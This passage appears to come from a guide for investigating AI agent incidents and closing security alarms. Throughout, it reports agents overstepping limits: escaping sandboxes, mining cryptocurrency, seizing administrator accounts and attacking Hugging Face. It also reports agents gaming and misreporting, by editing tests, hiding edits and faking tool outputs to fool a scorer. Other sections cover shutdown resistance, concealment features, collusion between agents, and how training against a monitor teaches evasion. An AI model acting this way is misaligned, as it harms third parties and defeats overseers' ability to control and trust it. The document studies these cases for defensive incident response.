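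The news coverage doesn't supply those details. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that the paper came out in December and attracted wide attention only in March, after the head of another AI company posted the passage on X. Alibaba, the research teams and the lead author, Weixun Wang, did not immediately respond to The Block's questions. Axios also received no immediate reply. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is an entry in an incident database, and its summary is labeled "AI generated". None of this coverage describes an outside examination of the logs, so an investigator should count it all as one source, the team's own report.

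Retellings can also add claims that the original report didn't make. The Block writes that the agent apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The team had called the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning, but hadn't described any such decision. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* is more careful and calls the origin of the mining unclear. Establishing a motive would require experiments on the model, and the team doesn't describe any.

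In March 2026, an X account named FutureLab2025 posted a reply that readers took to be Alibaba's. According to the post, a model assigned to investigate unusually high processor use on a server departed from its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The post said that safety monitoring caught this at once and that everything happened in a strictly isolated sandbox, with no effect outside it.

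If the statement is genuine, the mining is easier to explain, because a security task could well involve mining. It also counts against the theory that a malicious package was responsible, since the model would have created the miner itself. But the statement is hard to reconcile with the technical report, which describes activity beyond the sandbox's intended limits, a connection to an outside address, and violations in several runs that the team at first took for an ordinary security incident. The statement may describe only one of several episodes, and it too comes without logs.

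The sceptic's case is strong enough that the incident shouldn't count as an established example of an agent choosing to mine cryptocurrency. The matched records make it likely that code run by agents caused the activity, but they don't show where the code or the idea for it came from. The team could largely answer that by publishing, for one episode, the agent's complete input, its commands and a list of the software it had installed, with passwords and addresses removed.

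## Testing why the model did it

An investigator can establish from logs that an agent chose an action itself without learning why. Suppose the company's agent installs a new library and one of its 400 tests fails. Its instructions say that all tests must pass before it finishes, and that it should leave tests alone unless they are out of date. The agent edits the failing test so that it passes, and writes in its note that the update worked. The investigator has the exact command and has found nothing the agent read that suggested the edit, but he doesn't yet know what to repair.

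### Four explanations and their repairs

The agent may have mistaken the test for an outdated one, which its instructions allowed it to edit. If so, the company should give it a list of the tests that are out of date.

The agent's instructions may have conflicted. If the test was current and the new library couldn't pass it, the agent could not both leave the test alone and get every test to pass. In that case, the company has to write down which instruction takes priority and what the agent should do when it can't follow both. A list of outdated tests wouldn't help, because this test was current.

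The agent may have pursued a score by unintended means, which researchers call reward hacking. If a program scored the model during training by counting passed tests, edits like this one may have earned a good score. The model's developer then has to correct the scoring and retrain the model. Until then, the company can keep the tests where the agent can't change them.

Or the agent may have meant to deceive, that is, it wrote the note to make staff believe something it treated as untrue in its own reasoning. This is the most serious explanation for an operator, because staff could no longer rely on the agent's reports, or perhaps on its good behaviour in tests. They would need to check its work independently and may have to withdraw the model.

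More than one explanation can be right. An agent might edit the test to raise its score, then leave the edit out of its note so that the score stands. The investigator should therefore test the reason for each action separately.

### Experiments on a saved case

The experiments need the saved trajectory, the same version of the model and a sealed copy of the environment, where a repeated action can't do new damage.

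The investigator first reruns the whole task 100 times to measure how often the agent edits the test. Suppose it does so in 30 runs. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%. This shows that the edit wasn't a rare event and gives the investigator a baseline, but it doesn't explain why the agent made the edit.

Next he changes one feature of the prompt at a time, with 100 runs for each version.

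| Instructions | Runs with the edit | Edits missing from the note |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 24 |
| With a list of the outdated tests | 28 | 23 |
| With "a failing test is an acceptable result" | 6 | 5 |
| With "a program compares the test files afterwards" | 27 | 4 |

Each version differs from the original in only one sentence, so a difference in results too large for chance must come from that sentence. Adding the list of outdated tests had almost no effect, which counts against a misunderstanding. Telling the agent that a failing test is acceptable cut the edits from 30 to 6. Conflicting instructions could explain that drop, but so could reward hacking, since the sentence suggests that an honest failure will count as success. A prompt that would separate the two explanations better is "never edit a current test, even if the update then counts as a failure". An agent that was only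 confused about priorities should obey it, while one that pursues a score would still have a reason to make the edit.

The last row shows that the agent made about as many edits as before but reported most of them once it had read the note saying that a program would find them anyway. Deception would explain this result, but so would the simpler possibility that any mention of test files reminds the agent to report on them. The investigator can test the simpler explanation with a sentence that mentions the files but no comparison.

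To find out when the agent settled on the edit, the investigator can resample its trajectory. He keeps everything up to a chosen step fixed, lets the model continue from there many times, and then repeats this from later steps. Suppose the agent writes "this test looks wrong" in 20% of runs, and makes the edit in 90% of those and 15% of the others, for an overall rate of 30% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%). The sentence may have led to the edit, or the agent may already have been heading for the edit and written the sentence as a justification. To test this, the investigator can replace the sentence in the runs where it appears and let the model continue. If the edit rate in those runs falls to 15%, the sentence mattered, but if it stays near 90%, something earlier in the trajectory was responsible. The replacement has to be something the model might well have written, because a strange sentence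 could change the model's behaviour for other reasons.

Developers can also compare checkpoints, the copies of the model they usually save during training. If four successive checkpoints make the edit in 2%, 3%, 18% and 30% of runs, the developer should look closely at the tasks the model trained on between the second and the third. But the second checkpoint may have been too weak to reach the failing test. Starting every checkpoint from the same saved step of a run removes that problem. To show that particular training tasks caused the rise, the developer would have to retrain from the second checkpoint without them.

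The last experiment changes the model's activations while it works. Let a be the list of activations at one layer and v the direction of an internal feature, scaled to length 1. Researchers strengthen the feature by replacing a with a + αv, where α sets the strength. They suppress it by replacing a with

a − (a · v)v,

where a · v measures how much of the feature is present. With a = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), a · v is 3, and suppression leaves (0, 4).

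Suppose that suppressing a feature labelled "concealment" leaves the edits at 29 in 100 but cuts the number of edits missing from the note from 24 to 6. If suppressing a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the feature helps cause the omissions and plays little part in the edits. The label could still be wrong. Suppressing a feature for brevity would also reduce omissions, because the notes would be longer and mention more, so the investigator should check whether notes about ordinary jobs also get longer.

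### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Researchers who disagreed about whether AI models resist being switched off tested the question mainly by changing the prompt. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a simple task on a computer and warned them that the machine might shut down before they finished. The models had access to the shutdown mechanism, and several sometimes disabled it.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the same environment. They read the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. They report that the same clarification also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

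The experiment gives good evidence that unclear priorities caused the behaviour being studied. It can't rule out a weak tendency towards self-preservation, since a model with one might still obey a clear order, but such a tendency isn't needed to explain the result.

Palisade also tested clearer instructions in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). One version asked the model to "please allow yourself to be shut down" even if it had not completed the task. Another used "YOU MUST" instead of "please", and the strongest added that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted. The strongest version states which instruction takes priority, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain resistance under it.

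The two teams used different wording, which may partly explain their different results. The cleanest way to settle this would be to run both teams' prompts on the same versions of the same models.

Palisade's later journal paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown, at substantially different rates. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere, some models subverted it in up to 97% of trials, the highest rate for any combination.

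The rates also depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. To the researchers' surprise, models were consistently less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. An operator who tries to fix the behavior by adding a clear rule to the system prompt may therefore get less obedience than a test with the same rule in the user's message would suggest.

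Both sides of the dispute attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to complete the task, and neither interprets it as a general wish to survive. A model driven to complete its task would resist only if the shutdown would interrupt that task, while a model that wanted to survive would resist whatever the task was. An experimenter can distinguish the two motives by announcing the shutdown after the model has finished all its work, when the drive to complete the task no longer gives it a reason to interfere.

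Such a narrow motive doesn't obviously explain why a model would protect another model. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models did this, a behaviour the researchers call "peer preservation". Models did it more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario, but this is weak evidence about the motive, since a model can hardly protect another it doesn't know about. The researchers leave the cause open, mentioning patterns learned from human writing, a general aversion to harming other agents, and "something resembling AI solidarity".

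### Features behind a concealed action

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of the model had taken some worrying actions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that one version was supposed to end a single evaluation job but shut down others as well, which a misunderstanding could explain.

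The cases in which the model hid what it had done are harder to explain. Huang reports in the newsletter *Agentic AI* that an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the changes out of the record of edits. Another time, it used a prohibited method to get the exact answer to an estimation question and tried to disguise how accurate its answer was. Such cases made up less than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing. At that rate, a researcher would need at least 300,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, so studying the saved cases makes far more sense.

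In these cases, Anthropic's researchers found that internal features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. Huang overstates this finding by writing that it "confirmed" what the behaviour implied. It makes an innocent explanation, such as a wish to keep the record tidy, less likely. But a feature for avoiding suspicion might also be active when a model merely recognises that its action looks suspicious, and the feature's activity alone doesn't show that it contributed to the action.

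The card's analysis of "overly aggressive actions" goes further, with a section on internal representations "mediating destructive actions". To say that a representation mediates an action is to make a causal claim. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic identified causally important features by gradient attribution. This method estimates how much a feature contributed to an output from the feature's strength, f, and the rate at which the output y changes with it:

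contribution ≈ f × ∂y/∂f.

A feature with a strength of 4 and a rate of 0.5 has a contribution of 2. One with a strength of 10 and a rate of 0.01 has a contribution of only 0.1, so the most active feature isn't necessarily the most influential.

Gradient attribution is better causal evidence than activity alone, but it treats the relationship between f and y as a straight line. If y were f², a feature with a strength of 4 would have a rate of 8 and an estimated contribution of 4 × 8 = 32, but removing it would lower y by only 16. To confirm an attribution, researchers have to suppress the feature and run the model again.

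The effect of such a test can be hard to predict. The card discusses a "dual role" of features for "transgressive action". A representation of rule-breaking could plausibly help the model produce a forbidden action, but also help it recognise the action as forbidden and refuse. Strengthening the representation might then make the action more common in one situation and less common in another.

*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, describes how Anthropic also looked for signs in the activations that the model recognised a test without saying so, and studied whether suppressing them changed its behaviour. This matters for every experiment on a saved case, because a model that recognises the sealed copy as a test may behave better there than it did originally.

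The case for deception in the concealed edits rests on what the model did, what it wrote and which features were active. This evidence is consistent, which makes deception the most likely explanation, but none of it establishes that the concealment features caused the edits. Researchers could test that by resampling from just before each edit, with the features suppressed in half of the runs.

### The search for causes after July 2026

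OpenAI and outside researchers investigated why agents attacked Hugging Face, a much larger incident. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a specified flaw in a program into a working attack. A model proves its success by submitting a "flag", a piece of data from inside the target.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. In its technical report, OpenAI says that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

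(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

That is a very strong association, and OpenAI considers the unsolved tasks a significant factor in leading agents to probe their sandbox. But an agent that solves its task quickly has little reason to ask for help and less time to find the board. An experimenter could separate the effects of difficulty and time by giving some agents a hard task with a short time limit and others an easy task with a long one.

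OpenAI did vary how long agents could work, by giving them different token allowances for their written reasoning, some far larger than those in its products. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board. OpenAI set the allowances, so the agents' behaviour can't have determined them. That makes this result better evidence of a cause than the link with difficulty.

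A longer run also gives an agent more chances to go wrong, so more agents would join the board even if none became less careful. But OpenAI found that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on, which suggests that the chance per step rises too. A shorter limit reduces the risk either way, but if agents change course after repeated failure, the operator could also let them stop and report that a task seems impossible.

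In another experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. With the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products, the rate could drop to less than 1% of what it was with the lighter prompts used in research. The result is preliminary, but it shows that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show that the agents in July had misunderstood their limits.

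OpenAI also reviewed the written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent explored its environment, gained control of the machine and used that control to change the time. It also received a reward.

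This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and so did probing of infrastructure in one of them. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this communication began when models generalised from training with an official collaboration tool.

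The review works much like a comparison of checkpoints, because later training records come from later versions of the model. It makes reward hacking a convincing explanation, especially since the records include the rewards. However, a model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model will find more shortcuts even if it is no more inclined to look for them. OpenAI also decided after the incident what to search for. Retraining the model without the faulty tasks would be a stronger test, though an expensive one.

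METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents wrote about their motives. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. They used AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents did. An agent could have several reasons.

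| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not check these labels in detail and considers the two motives hard to tell apart.

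The order of events supports METR's reading, though. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that their wish to fool the scorer was the main reason for the attack. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions online. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main motive.

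The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check and that the calculated flags would have earned full marks. So a misunderstanding helped cause the attack, but it was about how OpenAI would score the work, not what the agents were allowed to do. They had instructions to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that other methods would fail. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents may have treated messages from other agents partly as instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to work together.

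The agents used deception as part of their effort to get a score. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool outputs, all of which were small tests as far as METR could find. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

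That last finding is less certain than the others. METR's analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the attacking agents also ran on that model. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under the harmless-sounding description "CI diagnostics", and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

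METR could not run the experiments that would test these motives directly. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so METR could not resample its decisions, and the model's training was outside the scope of the investigation. Forlini notes that OpenAI also didn't publish the exact prompt, which outsiders would need to vary the wording themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a fuller inquiry should ask, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would reliably address the causes. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months. Deactivating and encrypting the model was a sensible way to contain it, but an investigator who needs to know why it acted as it did will eventually have to run it again in an isolated environment.

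## When an alarm may be closed

Finding out why a model acted as it did can take months, and no operator can keep every alarm open that long. At some point, staff have to decide whether they know enough to close the alarm and let the agents continue. OpenAI's staff made several such decisions in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and other operators can learn from them what closing an alarm requires.

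### Four investigations at OpenAI

OpenAI meant the agents in its research environment to have no internet access or only controlled access. The agents got software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. On 12 May 2026, an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents were also using it to reach the internet.

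Around that time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI gives this one sentence in its technical report and doesn't say what the team asked, whether it told the security staff, or whether anybody looked for other agents doing the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw, but the team could have seen that agents were online without knowing how they got there. The messages had helped the agents get online, so it would have been useful to ask whether the two were connected. The activity continued, and on 17 June agents were exchanging messages through a second copy of the service.

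On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a program that was scanning the research environment for reachable machines. Responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test, which were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. But the previous evening, agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The responders apparently didn't check what access the agents had, since staff found evidence of an unauthorised account only eight days later.

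The agents' heavy use of the service made it unavailable late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, responders found the account and several unauthorised changes, which meant the agents had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, the company rebuilt the service, blocked the known weak points and told the vendor about the flaw. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

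The repair dealt with the route the agents had used, but nobody seems to have asked whether they would look for another. Responders had found the message board in June, but the leaders in charge of detection and response didn't know about it. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so the repair may have looked sound. Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website through the service, and that afternoon agents set up a new message board.

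The alarm on 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, concerned unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders again traced it to ExploitGym, and this time they stopped the test. They began shutting down the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alarm. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool itself, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out.

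OpenAI still didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone asked then whether its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out on 20 July. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

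Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI. According to Forlini, the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June and the halt on 19 July. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to interview staff. These interviews could show what the team did after its sighting in May and why on-call staff gave the advice they did in June.

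### Knowing the source is not enough

The June responders correctly identified where the activity came from, but an activity's source doesn't show whether it is permitted, limited or over. The scanning came from an authorised test, but the test didn't permit the agents to use a package service as a route through the network. The agents had already gained administrator rights, so the activity wasn't limited, and it continued for another week until the service failed.

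Hindsight makes it easy to judge the staff too harshly. Scanning is expected in a hacking test, and most alarms about it may well be harmless. If staff had let 200 tests continue after similar alarms and only this one led to serious harm, their advice would look more reasonable than if they had let only three continue. OpenAI hasn't published how many tests continued after such alarms.

A fair review uses only what the responders knew on 27 June or could have looked up that day. They had already found the message board and the route through the network. They could have checked the test's rules and the service's list of accounts, and asked whether other teams had seen anything similar. They couldn't have known that agents would later break into another company. So a reviewer can fairly criticize them for not asking questions they could have answered that day, but not for failing to foresee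 the attack.

It is less certain that better answers would have prevented the attack. When staff found the compromise on 5 July, they repaired it, and the agents were back online within three days. The same repair in June might only have made these events happen a week earlier. Keeping the test stopped until somebody understood the message board would have been more likely to prevent the attack, though agents in other tests and training runs used the same service.

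OpenAI judges that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline turns this into a claim that the signals could have prevented the breach. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, takes a similar view in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He found evidence that OpenAI's agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to the site as early as 13 May. He thinks catching this could have prevented the later attack, which may be true but can't be tested.

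The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own retrospective estimate, and it hasn't published the test behind it or how many other pages the monitor would have sent in the same weeks. An earlier page also helps only if people act on it. The alarm on 27 June came 14 days before the breach on 11 July, and the sighting in May about 46 days before. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, but this will help in a case like the one in June only if staff can't treat an alarm as false because it comes from a test.

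### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face had the opposite problem because it could see the effects of the attack but not its source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a monitoring program that collects security records from many systems and uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise. The company credits the discovery to correlating several signals, which means looking for signals that belong together.

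Correlating signals reduces false alarms. Suppose a company has 500 machines, and each of three signals appears on 1% of normal machines on any day. Each signal alone produces five false alarms a day. If the signals are independent, the chance that all three appear on a given normal machine on the same day is one in a million, which means about one false alarm every five and a half years across 500 machines. In practice, signals often share causes, such as a software update, so the combination will be more common, but still much rarer than any one signal.

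Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), this account is less favourable to the monitoring. Several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but their severity didn't rise as it should have, and the signals weren't combined into one picture during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the monitoring did correlate the signals, but late.

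OpenAI puts the first disclosure of data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, 11 July. According to noze, the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. The two events were nearly 58 hours apart. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

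The investigation covered more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. However, the first models it tried refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. An operator should choose and test such a model before it needs one.

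### Conditions for closing

The events at both companies suggest six conditions for closing an alarm. The case of agent 17, whose library update sent 60 megabytes to an unfamiliar address, shows how to apply them.

The first is a cause that explains all the observations. The investigator thinks an attacker hid the upload in the new version of the charting library. This explains every upload he found and why he found none from the older version. If any machine had made an upload before it installed the new version, the explanation would be incomplete and the case would have to stay open.

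He also needs evidence against the main rival explanations. For example, the upload from a laptop with no agent counts against the explanation that agent 17 itself made the decision.

Before closing an alarm, investigators must know what the activity could have reached as well as what it demonstrably touched. In this case, ten machines or runs sent data, so the company should replace every password that the library could have read on any of them. A quick search may not reveal the full extent. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs at Hugging Face found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the attacker's traffic.

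Even a careful account of how far an incident spread can be incomplete. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's late-July update counted four accounts on four services. Outside researchers later identified further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents, including activity on a dormant German wiki and the software repository RubyGems. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of the incidents only after third parties made them public. A closing note should therefore state which records staff searched and for which dates, so that readers don't take "no other cases found" as proof that none exist.

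The investigator must also confirm that the activity has ended. A quiet period while the agents are paused is not evidence of this, because paused agents do nothing. The company has to restart a few agents under close watch and see whether the activity returns. Suppose the agents would still send data out in one run in 100. The probability that 20 watched runs would all look clean is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so 20 clean runs would be very weak evidence that the activity has ended. Reaching 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and the watched runs must be as difficult and as long as the normal ones.

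Staff should also remove whatever the activity left behind, because it can cause more harm even after the activity stops. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access.

The fifth condition is that a named person makes the decision. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff "advised" on 27 June that the test could continue, but it doesn't name anyone who then decided. In August the company was still working out who must approve a restart. The decision-maker preferably shouldn't be the person whose experiment is waiting, since the delay holds up that person's own work. The decision-maker also needs the findings from related cases, which OpenAI's leaders lacked in July.

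Finally, the note must state what would reopen the case. For the library, suitable triggers are any new contact with the same address or a similar upload after an update from the same publisher. Reports from outsiders should count as triggers too. Triggers have to go into the monitoring program or onto somebody's task list, because the people who remember the case may be asleep or may have left the company when the next sign appears.

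OpenAI's decisions on 27 June and 7 July look like this when measured against the six conditions:

| Condition | 27 June: test continues | 7 July: tests resume |
|---|---|---|
| Cause explains everything | Source of the scanning found; no reported explanation for the agents' cooperation | Cause of the outage found; leaders unaware of the message board |
| Evidence against rivals | None reported | Changes to the service pointed to a compromise, not an ordinary breakdown |
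| Known extent | New administrator accounts missed | Compromise of the service found; no reported link to the internet access in May |
| Confirmed end | No, activity continued until 4 July | No, agents were online again on 8 July |
| Named person decides | None reported | None reported |
| Trigger for reopening | None reported | None reported |

"None reported" means only that OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention it. Staff may have done more than the company published.

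Few operators can apply all six conditions to every alarm. A company with 2,000 false alarms a day can't write a closing note for each one, but it can close them in groups. If 300 alarms seem to come from the same backup program, an investigator can check the program once, confirm that each alarm matches it in time, account and destination, and close them together. Any alarm that doesn't match stays open. Applying all six conditions makes sense for alarms that could indicate serious harm and for any that led staff to stop an agent.

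A case can also meet these conditions before anyone knows why a model acted as it did. For example, the company might know which agent edited a test, have undone the edit, and have moved the tests out of the agent's reach. It can then close the alarm and keep a separate inquiry into the motive open, as long as it records the open inquiry in the closing note. But if the containment depends on the motive, for instance because staff trust the agent not to try another route, the alarm has to stay open too.

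### Real, false and unresolved

A verdict of "real" or "false" needs positive evidence that the danger was present or absent. Finding nothing suspicious in half of the logs does not show that the alarm was false, especially if the other half is missing. For an alarm that signals agents acting outside their test, the verdict on 27 June should have been "real", even though the activity came from an authorised test and nobody had yet found damage.

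The third verdict, unresolved, applies when the evidence doesn't settle the question and staff have no reasonable way to get more. Suppose a monitor reports that an agent read a file of customer data, but the log for the next four minutes is missing. The agent may have sent the data somewhere, or the logging program may have crashed. This alarm is unresolved, though staff under pressure will be tempted to record it as false because they found no harm.

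Filing unresolved cases as false alarms would distort the records. If Snowflake's reviewers had done this with their 28 open cases, the 3.4% share of alarms that were real would have looked exact. Unresolved cases may also be more dangerous than average, since an agent that tampers with its logs leaves the kind of gap that keeps a case from being resolved. An operator should therefore count these cases separately and give the share of real alarms as a range.

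If a case remains unresolved, the company still has to decide what to do with the agent. It makes sense to base that decision on the remaining chance of danger, weighing the possible harm against the drawbacks of acting, as for a pause. If there is a 10% chance that the agent sent customer data, replacing the passwords it could have read is probably worth the trouble, but withdrawing the model may not be. The company could also let the agent work without access to customer data until the next review.

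Each unresolved case should have an owner, a review date and a list of the records that would settle it. The staff should keep the evidence at least until that date and repair the gap that prevented a verdict, in this case by sending the logs to a second machine. Before they close any new case, they should search the unresolved ones for the same agent, account, address or service. At OpenAI, such a search in June might have connected the alarm with the sighting in May, if somebody had filed the sighting.

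If nothing new has turned up by the review date, a manager may accept the risk and stop work on the case. The verdict should remain "unresolved", because the passage of time doesn't show that the alarm was false.

Some incidents must also be reported to an authority. According to The Next Web, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The duty applies once a model is on the market, and the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was never put on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, has since been released, so the duty may still cover part of the incident. Operators should also check California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, and record in their response plans the current deadlines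 and what starts each period. If a period runs from discovery rather than from the verdict, a report can be overdue before the case is closed. OpenAI's date of discovery could arguably be 27 June, 5 July or 20 July.

### Repairing the detector

After a false alarm, the operator should correct the specific error that caused it. Raising the threshold or exempting a whole class of work is quicker, but both changes hide later dangers.

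Suppose the company's monitor of network destinations raises 60 false alarms a month, and 40 of them come from agents checking links in the company's documentation. The company also tests the monitor on 50 staged dangerous tasks. In ten of these, an agent sends data out while checking links. The monitor catches 29 of the 50, including six of those ten. The company tries three repairs and runs all 50 tasks again after each one.

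| Repair | False alarms a month | Known dangers caught (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 29 |
| Raise the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 | 13 | 15 |
| Exempt all link checks | 20 | 23 |
| Ignore only addresses that appear in the documentation | 22 | 28 |

Raising the threshold removes the most false alarms, but the monitor then misses nearly half of the dangers it used to catch. Exempting link checks makes it miss all six dangers it used to catch in that kind of work, and an attacker who learned of the exemption could use it. The last repair removes almost as many false alarms and misses one danger, a task in which somebody had planted the attacker's address in the documentation. The company can deal with that by ignoring an address only after a person has approved the page it appears on.

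The retest is necessary because even a narrow correction can have side effects. It should include the case that caused the false alarm, the known dangers, and new dangerous cases that resemble the false alarm. The company should hold back some of these cases until the repair is finished, and then reset the threshold using new safe tasks.

Developers can repair a probe that reacted to the word "emergency" by adding harmless training examples with that word and dangerous ones without it.

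OpenAI staff traced the June alarm to ExploitGym, a hacking test. Scanning is common in such tests, so staff might have decided to ignore similar alarms from ExploitGym in future, though OpenAI's report doesn't suggest that they did. A broad exemption might have silenced the alarm on 19 July, which responders also traced to ExploitGym and which led them to stop the test.

### Training a model against its own alarm

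When an alarm turns out to be real, developers may want to train the model not to set it off again. The obvious method is to lower the model's training score whenever the monitor fires. However, the model can avoid this penalty entirely either by stopping the dangerous behaviour or by continuing it in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

The signal gets worse even if the model learns no new ways to cheat. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 training tasks and the monitor flags 80 of those. Suppose also that training with the penalty cuts the flagged cases from 80 to 8 but leaves the 20 unflagged cases unchanged. Alarms fall by 90%, but cheating falls by only 72%, and the monitor's detection rate drops from 80% to 29% (8 of 28 cases). If the unflagged cheating also earns a good score, training will make it more common.

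How the signal fails depends on what it measures. A model under pressure to avoid setting off a monitor that reads its written reasoning could leave the plan out of the text and still carry it out. If the monitor is a probe, the model's activations could shift so that the same behaviour no longer resembles the dangerous examples. A firewall log or similar record is harder to spoil, because a connection leaves a trace whatever the model writes or computes. However, the model could still learn to use a destination that the monitor classifies as normal.

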